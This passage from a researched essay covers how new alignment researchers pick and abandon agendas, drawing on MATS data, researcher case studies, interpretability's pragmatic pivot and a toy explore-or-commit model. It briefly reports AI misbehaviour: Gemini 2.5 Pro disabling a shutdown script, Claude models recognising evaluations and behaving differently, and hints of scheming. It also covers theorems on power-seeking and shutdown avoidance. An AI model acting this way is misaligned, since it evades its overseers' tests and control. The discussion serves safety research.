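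Neither figure measures a change of belief. Fellows might value a mentor for introductions, computing budget or help with a bug, and they can be grateful for these without agreeing with the mentor on anything. The percentages are also rather unreliable. In the summer survey, two almost identical comments praising help with everything from "advanced linear algebra to general research direction" came with shares of 65% and 40%.

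Some comments suggest that mentors had a real influence on fellows. One fellow had learned "what questions to ask, standards of proof, etc.", which is almost the exact wording of the table's third row. Another thought they "would have worked on far less promising stuff" without the mentor's research taste. They may well be right, but a fellow who has adopted a mentor's taste will use it to judge the mentor's suggestions, and will tend to find them promising whether or not they are.

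Fellows seem to have improved at theory of change partly through sources other than their mentor. Those who gave their mentor less of the credit were more likely to report getting better at it. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that coaching and other parts of the programme contributed to the improvement.

Mentors also affected how much of the rest of the field fellows saw. MATS ran a four-session survey course before the summer research began, and some mentors told their fellows to give it low priority. About a quarter of the fellows attended no sessions, and only about 15% attended all four. A mentor can also open his own agenda to debate. The following winter, Neel Nanda's preparatory month included a discussion of whether interpretability is useful.

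The topics of MATS projects show what fellows worked on, which depended heavily on which mentors MATS had picked. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability, while half a year earlier only about a fifth of projects had been on mechanistic interpretability. The two categories aren't quite the same, but a change in the mix of mentors is a much more plausible explanation than a new group of fellows independently coming to a different view of the field. In the summer cohort, about a quarter of fellows had chosen a project from their mentor's list or been assigned one.

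The fellows' ratings of how well they understood the major organisations' agendas don't measure belief either, because someone can understand an agenda well and still think it is hopeless. Those ratings rose by 1.75 points in summer 2023 and by a similar amount the following winter.

### From a five-year PhD to a 12-week fellowship

Fellows get much less time with their mentors than PhD students in academic science do. Two hours a week over a summer fellowship adds up to 24 hours, while one hour a week over a five-year PhD adds up to about 250. If influence grows with contact, a fellowship mentor should have much less of it, though an extension with the same mentor narrows the gap.

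However, an hour with a mentor may influence a fellow more than it would a chemistry student. The chemistry student arrives after studying chemistry for four years and hearing a dozen professors disagree. A fellow who took a 30-hour course in January and joined a stream in June has had little chance to form views she would keep if her mentor disagreed. Chemistry advisers also don't usually teach students why chemistry matters, while an alignment agenda comes with its own account of the problem, so beliefs about what matters are a much larger share of what an alignment mentor teaches.

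The setting at MATS, however, weakens a mentor's influence. Fellows spend their days among people from other streams, who will tell them what is wrong with their agenda, whereas many PhD students mostly see their own group. This probably affects fellows' beliefs more than their methods, since people argue about agendas at dinner but rarely about how they check their data.

The biggest difference is in what counts as success. Ma and Xing measured it by citations, prizes or academy membership, and Liénard by whether people trained anyone. An alignment agenda can do well on all of these and still not make AI safer. A researcher who leaves her mentor's agenda because its central assumption is false has made a good decision even if her citations fall. So the finding that a moderate distance from the mentor is best for citations is of very little help to Ruth in deciding how far to move from hers.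 Liénard's measure would also count a safety researcher at an AI company as having dropped out if she never supervised a student.

The samples leave out many people who matter here. Xing and colleagues could study the long-run effect of distance only in scientists with careers of at least 30 years, and hardly anyone has worked on alignment that long. They also note that they can't count people who tried to become independent early and then left science. Zeng and colleagues included only pairs who had published together before the mentee graduated, but many fellows never publish with their mentor.

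The patent study probably carries over best, because it rests on a general point about how people choose each other rather than on how science rewards them. I expect a three-month mentor to have some influence on how the fellow approaches questions they had never thought about. These studies don't show how large that influence is or whether it lasts.

### A study at the admission cut-off

A fellowship could measure a first mentor's influence fairly easily by comparing the last applicant a mentor accepts with the first one rejected. Mentors already rank applicants, and these two are usually very similar. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who narrowly missed a place that winter as generally quite talented. If both people answer the same questions before the decision and again afterwards, the difference in how their answers change is a reasonable estimate of the stream's effect.

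| Part of imprinting | Question for both applicants and the mentor |
|---|---|
| Topics | If a funder paid you for a year with no conditions, what would you work on? |
| Methods | A model sometimes lies to its users. What would you do in the first week to find out why? |
| Standards of evidence | Here is an invented result with its data. How likely is it to hold on another model? |
| Beliefs about what matters | How likely is it that interpretability will catch a deceptive model before other methods do? |

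Suppose the mentor answers the last question with 70%, and both applicants start at 30%. After the summer, the fellow says 55% and the rejected applicant, who has been reading at home, says 40%. The 15-point difference between them is the stream's effect, and it is a bit more than a third of the 40 points that first separated the fellow from her mentor.

One pair doesn't provide enough data, and neither does one stream, even one as large as Nanda's. If changes typically vary by 20 points from person to person, a study with five people on each side of the cut-off would reliably detect only a shift of about 35 points or more. A study with 60 pairs from many streams could detect a shift of about 10 points. MATS could collect that many pairs within a year from 20 streams per cohort.

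A lottery would be better still. Mentors could name two applicants they can't rank and choose between them with a coin flip, so that any small difference in ability wouldn't affect who is chosen. Some mentors would refuse, but a mentor who really can't say which applicant is better loses little by agreeing.

Applicants have a reason to flatter a mentor who is about to judge them, so someone outside the programme should collect their answers and promise that no mentor will see the responses. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply a second time, so they should be paid to do so. In a stream like Nanda's, the first round of questions has to come before the preparatory phase, because the applicants he rejects at the end of that phase have already spent weeks learning from him.

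What we learn from comparing fellows with rejected applicants also depends on what those applicants do next. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise, about half mentioned independent research and 41% mentioned a job at a tech company. Comparing fellows with people who took those paths shows the effect of having a mentor at all. Studying applicants who missed one stream and joined another would show whether people drift towards whichever mentor they happen to get, which is closer to what critics of early apprenticeship fear.

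Even a large shift wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign, because the mentor might be right and have good arguments. To separate learning from deference, the study should include questions outside the mentor's expertise. If an interpretability mentor's fellows also move towards his opinions on export controls, they are probably deferring to him. Asking everyone for the best objection to their own answer would help too, since a fellow who has thought about an argument can usually say where it is weakest.

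The last round of questions should come about two years later, once most fellows have left their mentors. Only that round would measure imprinting, so a study that began with the summer 2027 cohort wouldn't produce those results until 2029.

Ruth can do a small version of this by herself. Before the stream starts, she writes down her answers to the four questions and doesn't look at them again until August. She can't compare herself with a similar applicant who was rejected, so she won't learn what she would have thought otherwise. But where an answer has changed, she can try to name the argument or experiment that changed it. If she can't, she has probably picked up the new answer from her mentor.

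## What happens when researchers leave their first agenda

Some alignment researchers have left their first agenda and spoken publicly about the change. Their accounts are a rough guide to which parts of early training last and which a researcher may have to unlearn.

### Two fellows in a cold office

Jesse Hoogland joined MATS in winter 2022–23, in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, meaning AI that behaves well in training while hiding another goal. During the fellowship, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He helped organise two conferences on the subject, and in June 2023 he and his colleagues began planning Timaeus, the research organisation he now directs.

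Timaeus works on *developmental interpretability*. Most interpretability researchers inspect a finished network, while Hoogland and his colleagues look for structures as they form. They use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that treats every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point on a landscape, where lower ground means fewer mistakes on the training data. Training moves the network downhill. The shape of the ground around the network depends on how complicated its current solution is, so a sudden change in shape can be a sign that the network has switched to a different way of doing the task.

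Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* explains that researchers hope to use such signs to notice deception or a dangerous ability as it emerges and step in early. So Hoogland seems to have kept his original worry but changed how he looks for the problem. He told the podcast Manifold that a model can learn the same behaviour from data in many ways, so nobody can guarantee what it will do in a new situation. That belief is a good reason to study how the model learned.

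He also kept his mentor. Hoogland names Hubinger among his main influences, and Hubinger was advising Timaeus when it launched.

But before Hoogland took an interest in deceptive AI, he studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, where he went to his professors with the idea of using physics to study neural networks. A mathematical theory of how networks learn is arguably closer to that idea than to anything in Hubinger's stream. He may have been returning to that earlier interest as much as leaving deceptive AI.

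His new agenda has changed too. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) compares what the organisation did with what it had told funders it would do. Timaeus never built a planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, though someone else completed a similar project with a closely related method. It also dropped a study of one kind of jailbreak and worked on related questions instead. The planned work on deceptive alignment became a position paper, and the applied part now deals with biases in the models that developers use to score other models' answers.

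Hoogland shared an office at MATS with Marius Hobbhahn, another of Hubinger's fellows. During the fellowship, Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability, including a study of "double descent", in which a model's performance on new data gets worse as the model grows and then improves again. He later founded Apollo Research, which is now better known for testing how models behave and has shown that Claude can tell when someone is evaluating it. Apollo continued to work on interpretability at first, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists at least five people from Apollo as authors.

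In his testimonial for MATS, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could see each other's research without committing to anything. He doesn't mention changing his mind about an agenda. His case is decent evidence that contacts outlast a fellowship project, but it doesn't help a newcomer decide when to leave an agenda.

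Thomas Larsen trained with Wentworth, then with Nate Soares, and continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He left to found an organisation that lobbied for AI safety policy, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. He says MATS gave him a much deeper view of the alignment problem, which could be useful in policy even if none of his theoretical work was.

### Thousands of hours on power-seeking

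Alex Turner is much more openly regretful. As a PhD student at Oregon State University, he studied why AI systems might try to gain power, and he discussed this work on AXRP (2021). In a simple example of his core argument, an agent can go left, where someone switches it off, or right, where it can still reach any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, going right is the best choice three times out of four. Turner proved much more general versions, in which the best behaviour for most rewards is to keep options open and therefore to avoid shutdown.

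By 2024, Turner thought the theorems were about the wrong kind of system. They apply to an agent that picks the best actions for its reward, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't typically create such agents. Reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters, which doesn't imply that the finished network has reward as its goal. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" because of this confusion, and that he had to rework much of his view of alignment to get rid of it.

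Turner also came to reject a popular argument that resembles his own theorems. It holds that far more goals would lead a model to fake good behaviour than would make it sincerely well behaved, so training will probably produce a faker. Turner quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's reply that there are also far more ways for a network to memorise its training data and fail on everything else than to learn the general rule, but networks learn general rules all the time. In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", since he wrote two papers on them.

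Turner's regret doesn't settle whether he was right to change his mind. He could be right about his theorems and still have become too optimistic about the danger that led him to them. Hubinger agreed that counting goals or functions this way is invalid, but said his own arguments had always counted something else, which Turner didn't believe. Turner had also set aside the case where developers deliberately train a model to act on its own. When a reader asked about very long training on tasks that reward only the outcome, Turner agreed it could be a very bad idea. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* listed hints of scheming among newer models' behaviors.

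Turner's next agenda was *shard theory*, the idea that training gives a network many small drives that different situations activate. In a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze, he turned one of these drives up or down by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the network's internal activity. Researchers now use steering vectors on large language models without believing in shard theory.

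Then he tried and failed to raise models' benchmark scores with steering vectors. On his website, where he writes as TurnTrout, he describes noticing himself make excuses and then realising that losing a bet hurt most. He says it was all easier after he made himself say that he had been wrong to be excited about the direction and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right.

Turner's oldest line of work, training AI systems to avoid large side effects such as breaking vases while cleaning a room, hasn't proved useful yet either. He still thinks the method might be useful for AI agents, but admits that asking the agent to check with you first may be enough. He now works on alignment at Google DeepMind, so spending several years on agendas he has doubts about evidently didn't ruin his career.

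### Who writes about leaving

When Nanda's team announced its change of direction, a long-standing critic of interpretability thanked him in the comments and added, "Most people pivot quietly."

The main problem with learning from these cases is that newcomers mostly hear from people who succeeded, as with career advice. Researchers who stayed with their first agenda for years out of habit may not realize it, and those who switched, made little progress and returned to software engineering mostly don't post about it. MATS picked Hoogland, Hobbhahn and Larsen for a page that advertises MATS, and it has little reason to feature alumni who left the field.

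The stories researchers tell about leaving an agenda are probably tidier than what happened. People who were convinced by an argument have something to write about, and those who left because a grant ran out or they disliked their mentor may later remember having doubted the theory of change. The published cases therefore make switching look easier and more principled than it usually is. Turner's accounts are better evidence than most because they make him look bad.

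### When the agenda moves under you

People can also lose their first agenda without leaving it. This happened to many interpretability researchers in 2024 and 2025.

Interpretability researchers originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. If they could do this for a language model, they could look for the part responsible for lying, or show that there wasn't one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that they started by looking for single neurons that matched single concepts, such as one that always fired for cats, but soon gave up on that approach. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

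*Sparse autoencoders* were supposed to unpack a model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of them. If every pattern stood for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher could see which concepts the model was using. Researchers judged an autoencoder by how few patterns it needed and how accurately it rebuilt the original list from them.

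Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders. One set took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3, according to Wiblin. The scores improved, but the team didn't know what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a slightly better one was good for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

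The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a detector built from their readable patterns would cope better with unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. Much simpler tools, such as probes and steering vectors, worked better than autoencoders for finding or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind. Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for, such as when uncovering a goal that someone had secretly trained into a model.

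Others found problems with the field's standards of evidence. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Such networks have learned nothing, so there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

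Nanda's team had already cut back its work on autoencoders when it announced in December 2025 that it was giving up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It called the new approach *pragmatic interpretability*. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then find a *proxy task* that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest method first. If they are exploring out of curiosity, they stop after a set time, ideally two weeks, and check whether they have found anything that helps with a real task.

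The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector much as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, but from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering vectors of this kind had disappointed Turner on benchmarks, but autoencoders, which needed far more resources, didn't beat this one.

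Several readers objected. One argued that thinking about impact and payoffs within ten years steers researchers away from important discoveries, since Newton couldn't have written a theory of change for mechanics before inventing it. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Before these objections, Google DeepMind had granted that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thought too many researchers were already doing so because they enjoyed it.

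### A year later

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully and now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is some evidence for this direction that two of the biggest labs now agree on it, although their teams talk to each other and face the same pressure to be useful to an AI company.

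Lindsey's reasons also complicate the advice to start simple. In 2025, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. But newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey expects reading their reasoning to work less well and wants more tools that inspect internal activity directly. A researcher who dismissed those tools as a waste of time in 2025 would have left them just as they became more necessary.

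Autoencoders have come back in another form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that the descriptions can include invented details, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. More broadly, it argues that requiring researchers to beat simple methods on every task selects for work that scores well, whether or not it improves understanding.

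Nick Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, the assumption that made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. In October 2026, he wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread that evidence. He argues that the early image model was hard to read mostly because its design was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. He found that after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary check of one language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he looked at have one main function.

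Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, a company that would benefit if it were true. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. It found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the big labs knows whether results like Goodfire's hold for models with unpublished designs.

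If Cammarata is right, researchers left neurons for autoencoders because of a mistake, and then spent years learning to correct for a problem that mostly didn't exist. He had the experience to notice this because he had worked on neurons before the field moved away from them. So an abandoned agenda can become useful again, and it helps if somebody still remembers how to work on it.

### What someone could take with them

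Joseph Bloom trained under Nanda in winter 2023–24 and wrote SAE Lens, a widely used software package for sparse autoencoders. He also worked on a paper about a flaw in these autoencoders, which can learn an odd pattern like "starts with E but isn't the word elephant" instead of "starts with E". He now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that studies, among other things, how to catch models that deliberately do badly on tests. He seems to have done fine after changing agendas, though few people had put more work into autoencoders.

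The table gives a rough estimate of what a less prominent researcher who spent 2024 on autoencoders could still use at the end of 2026.

| What they had in 2024 | What it was worth by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Practice at reading and changing a model's internal activity | A lot, since steering, probes and the newer monitors all need it |
| The habit of listing rival explanations and testing them | A lot, even in projects that only change the prompt |
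| Colleagues who knew their work | Probably a lot, because many of them moved in the same direction |
| Skill at improving reconstruction scores | Little, unless they work on the newer autoencoders |
| The belief that single neurons are too tangled to study | In doubt since Cammarata's essay |
| The belief that safety requires near-complete understanding | Out of favour with the teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

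The judgment that the skills transfer comes mostly from Nanda's team, who have those skills and would like them to be valuable. They admit that careful hypothesis-testing is not unique to interpretability. A newcomer could therefore learn the habit in almost any well-run experimental stream and take it with her.

Theorists can carry less over to a new agenda than experimentalists can. Turner could reuse very little of his proofs once he stopped believing in their premises, whereas someone whose autoencoder experiment fails still knows how to program an autoencoder. Before she joins a stream, Ruth could also ask what she would still be able to do if the agenda's main assumption turned out to be false in two years. Most experimental streams would leave her with practical skills. Some theoretical ones may leave her mainly with mathematical skills, which are still useful, but she would want to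 be more confident in the assumption before she started.

Researchers who change agendas automatically keep their skills. They also keep their old beliefs, which Turner says take serious effort to root out. That effort is easy to skip when the whole team changes direction together. A fellow who followed Nanda into autoencoders in 2024 and out again in 2025 kept her mentor and colleagues, and probably ended up with better research habits. But if she moved both times because he did, she still hasn't chosen an agenda herself.

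## When exploring pays and when it costs too much

Alex Turner spent years on agendas he now doubts. He might have found a better one sooner if he had looked around more. But a newcomer who spends a year comparing agendas has a year less to work on the best of them.

Choosing between joining one agenda and surveying the field first is an *explore-or-commit problem*. The usual example is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates. Each coin put into an unfamiliar machine teaches the gambler something about it, but that coin could have gone into the best machine found so far. Playing only the first machine and trying a new one with every coin are both bad plans. It usually makes sense to explore early, when the gambler still has plenty of coins to use on any good machines they find.

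How much to explore depends on how much the machines differ, how quickly the gambler can tell a good one from a bad one, how many coins there are, and how long it takes to walk between machines. The same factors matter for a newcomer choosing between agendas. The model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate roughly how much each one matters.

### A hundred weeks to spend

Suppose Ruth has 100 weeks for alignment research. Each agenda has a weekly value to her between 0 and 1, which depends on how good the agenda is and how good she would be at it. She doesn't know this value in advance, and every value in that range is equally likely. If she picks an agenda at random and stays, she can expect 0.5 a week, or 50 in total.

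She will do better if she can compare several agendas and take the best. The best of n agendas has an average value of n/(n+1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n+1 gaps that are equal on average, and the best agenda is one gap below 1. The best of two averages 0.67, and the best of four averages 0.80.

Ruth could compare n agendas by reading about each one for four weeks, which produces nothing of value besides the comparison. Her expected total is the weeks she has left times the expected value of the best agenda, or (100 − 4n) · n/(n+1). Or she could work on each agenda for 12 weeks, about the length of a fellowship. This takes longer, but each trial produces 6 on average, so her expected total is 6n + (100 − 12n) · n/(n+1).

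The two "ideal" columns in the table assume that she always identifies the best agenda and loses nothing by changing agendas. The other two columns each relax one of these assumptions.

| Agendas compared | Reading, ideal | Reading, right half the time | Trying, ideal | Trying, 8 weeks lost per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 62.7 | **54.7** |
| 3 | 66.0 | **55.0** | **66.0** | 50.0 |
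| 4 | **67.2** | 54.6 | 65.6 | 41.6 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 31.3 |

In the ideal case, Ruth does about equally well by reading about four agendas (67.2) or trying three (66.0). Both results are about a third better than picking at random.

The benefit of looking at one more agenda shrinks quickly. Reading about a fourth raises the expected value of the best from 0.75 to 0.80. That adds 4.2 over the remaining 84 weeks, but the reader gives up four weeks at 0.75, or 3. A fifth agenda adds about 2.7, and the reader gives up 3.2. So in this model, someone who has carefully compared four agendas would lose more than they gain by reading about just one more.

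People who favour joining an agenda early doubt that a newcomer learns much from reading. If reading identifies the best agenda only half the time and otherwise leaves Ruth with a random pick, the most she can get from it is 55.0, which is still better than 50, but most of the benefit is gone. Trials aren't fully reliable either, because Ruth learns more from them about her own fit than about whether the agenda will make AI safer.

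### What a switch costs

The *switching cost* is the time and standing a researcher loses by moving from one agenda to another. She has to learn new papers and tools, and produces little while learning them. Most people who know her work are in the old agenda, so she also has to earn the trust of new colleagues.

Suppose each switch takes Ruth eight weeks. If she tries three agendas, she switches twice, and there is a two in three chance that she has to switch back because the best one wasn't the last. That makes 2⅔ switches on average, or about 21 weeks. Her total falls from 66.0 to 50.0, the same as if she had picked an agenda at random and stayed with it. If she tries only two, her total is 54.7.

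More generally, if each switch takes s weeks, three trials yield 66 − 2s and two yield about 62.7 − s. Three trials are best if a switch takes less than about three weeks, and two are best if it takes between about three and nearly 13. If a switch takes longer than that, Ruth should stay where she started.

Real switches probably cover this whole range. Someone who moves from probes to steering vectors might lose a week or two, because both involve working with a model's internal activity. Moving from interpretability to AI control might take a month. Moving from interpretability to agent foundations could take most of a year for someone who needs to learn the mathematics. These are guesses, but they suggest that "switching is easy" and "switching is slow" could both be good advice, depending on the move.

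Ruth can also do better by not fixing the number of trials in advance. Suppose she works on one agenda for 12 weeks and stays if it is better than average. If it isn't, she moves once and keeps the second agenda however good it is. The first 12 weeks yield 6. Half the time she stays and gets 66 from the other 88 weeks, because an above-average agenda is worth 0.75 a week on average. Otherwise, she loses eight weeks and spends the last 80 at 0.5 a week, for 40. Her expected total is 6 + 33 + 20 = 59.0.

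That beats both two and three planned trials, even though she never tries a third agenda. It also still does well when switching takes a long time, since she switches only half the time. Each extra week that a switch takes lowers her total by only a quarter of a week.

But she has to know what average looks like, which is hard if interpretability is the only agenda she has seen. So even someone who plans to learn by doing has a reason to survey the field a bit.

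### Twenty-six weeks to spend

Ruth's savings last only 26 weeks. Picking an agenda at random yields 13.0 over that time. Reading about two agendas for four weeks each leaves 18 weeks at 0.67 per week, which yields 12.0. At this reading speed, comparing two agendas is worth it only if she has more than 32 weeks. Two 12-week trials would yield 13.3 if switching took no time, but losing one week between them would reduce that to 12.5.

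Ruth considered a faster survey that gives each of four agendas two weeks. This leaves 18 weeks at 0.80 a week, which yields 14.4. So a quick survey might be better than none for someone short of time. But if quick reading finds the best agenda only half the time, the plan yields 11.7, and she would do better to pick at random.

Ruth also doesn't know in January whether 26 weeks is the right horizon. If a fellowship and a job follow, her choice of agenda could affect years of work, and a few weeks of reading would be short by comparison. If nobody offers her a place, she will probably go back to software engineering in July.

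Suppose she is equally likely to have 26 weeks or 100. Reading about three agendas then yields 38.3 on average, compared with 31.5 for picking one at random. The 100-week career matters so much more that she should plan mostly for that case.

But this assumes that reading doesn't affect her chance of the long career, and it probably does. Twelve weeks of reading leave her with no research to show and nobody to recommend her. If they lower her chance of a long career from 50% to below about 38%, she would be better off picking at random and starting work. Someone in Ruth's position could lose more from the offers she might miss than from the weeks she spends surveying. She can reduce that risk by surveying in the evenings during a project, or by choosing a survey that produces something an employer can look at, such as repeated experiments.

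Other researchers have a short horizon because they expect AI to take over most of their work soon. In the ideal version of the model, someone with 52 useful weeks left should still read about three agendas, but this yields 30.0 compared with 26.0 for a random pick. That 15% gain is less than half the gain with 100 weeks. Someone with 500 weeks should read about ten agendas, which would take 8% of their time. Short timelines are therefore a reason to explore less in total, but not necessarily for a smaller share of the time available.

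### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that people improve with practice. If Ruth gets more done in her fortieth week on an agenda than in her fourth, switching early sets her back by more than the weeks she loses. But her practical skills would carry over to most experimental agendas.

The agendas' values may also be spread very differently. Suppose nine agendas in ten are worth nothing to her and the tenth is worth 1. A random pick then yields 10 on average over 100 weeks, and reading about nine agendas first yields 39.2, if she can recognise the good one. Wentworth thinks most current work avoids the hard part of the problem, so it makes sense that he wants newcomers to keep discarding ideas. Someone who thinks the serious agendas are all roughly equally good should hardly explore.

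Nobody really picks an agenda at random, either. Ruth would choose one that appealed to her or that someone she trusts recommended. If such picks average 0.6, she gets 60 without exploring, and the best survey adds only about 7, compared with 17 over a random pick.

In the model Ruth can also join any agenda she likes, whereas in practice someone has to accept her. The value of each agenda is fixed in the model, but interpretability looked quite different in 2025 than in 2023. The model also counts only the benefit to Ruth. If she discovers that an agenda doesn't work and publishes the reasons, she saves other people from trying it, so the field may benefit from more exploring than is good for her.

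### When scientists explore

The model suggests exploring first and committing afterwards. Researchers have studied whether successful scientists do this, though they mostly measure success by citations, which can't show whether an alignment agenda works.

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at what happens before a *hot streak*, a period in which someone produces several of their most successful works close together. They studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. For the scientists, they grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across those topics. They compared the real careers with copies in which the hot streak began at a random time.

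Scientists' work was unusually varied before a hot streak and unusually focused during it. John Fenn, for example, worked on many topics in chemistry before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, which won him a Nobel prize in 2002. When scientists explored and then focused, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than at a random time. When they explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first, a hot streak was less likely than usual to begin. The results for artists and directors were similar.

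The scientists seem to have compared their options rather than simply followed their latest success or found a good field by luck. The topic they focused on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored.

The effect is modest, as Liu and colleagues say. If the usual chance of starting a hot streak in some period were 10%, exploring and then focusing would raise it to about 12%. Exploring may also not be the cause at all. A scientist who finds something important will naturally drop other projects to work on it, so a discovery could cause both the focus and the hot streak. The sample also includes only people with long careers, so it leaves out those who explored for three years, published little and had to leave.

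In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about young scientists. They studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals, and measured how often consecutive papers were on different topics. The most productive tenth switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that funders encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics.

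They also found that physicists in general switched topics little at first and most often around the twentieth year of their careers. The gambler with the slot machines should do roughly the reverse. Zeng and colleagues suggest that young physicists play safe because they can't risk failing, and feel free to take risks later. If so, exploring early may help researchers find a good topic but make it harder to keep a job, a problem Ruth has on a smaller scale.

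The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues identified topics in much the same way as Zeng and colleagues, whose method they borrowed, but the two studies made different comparisons. Zeng and colleagues compared physicists with one another, while Liu and colleagues mainly compared periods within each person's career. Someone can switch topics less than most of their colleagues and still do most of that switching shortly before their best work. Liu and colleagues found that even people who usually stay focused tend to explore more before a hot streak.

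Early switching might also be associated with low productivity without causing it. Zeng and colleagues point out that scientists may switch because their area is uninteresting or too difficult to make progress in. A physicist who leaves a hopeless topic after two years will have published less than one who started on a good topic, but staying wouldn't have helped.

### Broad experience and Nobel prizes

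The best-known recent argument for early breadth comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science* of 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers in science, sport, music and other fields. It compares the very best with people just below them, which in science means comparing Nobel laureates with winners of major national honours. One dataset has 45 German laureates and 307 winners of Germany's highest science award.

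The laureates had more experience outside their main discipline than the runners-up. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen laureate would have broader experience than a randomly chosen runner-up roughly two times in three. The laureates had also progressed more slowly at first. They were less likely to have won a scholarship as students and took longer to become professors.

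Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, which is the idea behind the model above. They may also become better at learning new things. Finally, they may avoid burning out or getting stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy.

This comparison has a serious problem as evidence for surveying first, because it includes only scientists who reached the top. Suppose that half of all scientists are early stars and half have broad experience, that the two traits are unrelated, and that scientists reach the top if they have at least one of them and not otherwise. Out of 100 scientists, 75 reach the top. Fifty of those were early stars, and half of the 50 have broad experience. The other 25 weren't early stars, and all of them have broad experience. Anyone who studied only the 75 would conclude that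 early success and breadth work against each other, although they are unrelated in the full group of 100.

The researcher Michel Nivard made this objection to the review. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the negative link between early and adult performance "is the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse early predictors of success. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*, a page for parents and coaches, agrees that late developers are common at the top, but says a sample of only elites can't show that specialising early makes people plateau.

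Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations: that elite performers differ too little from one another, and that extreme scores tend to become less extreme over time. They rejected both because neither would turn a positive relationship into a negative one. Selecting on success can do that, so their answer doesn't address Nivard's objection.

Their figures also show that the results depend heavily on the comparison group. In sport, people who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as everyone else to reach senior ones, so early success strongly predicts later success in the population as a whole. Among adults below world class, practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference to performance. A newcomer who hopes to become a good alignment researcher, but not necessarily a world-class one, may learn more from that result than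 from the findings on Nobel laureates.

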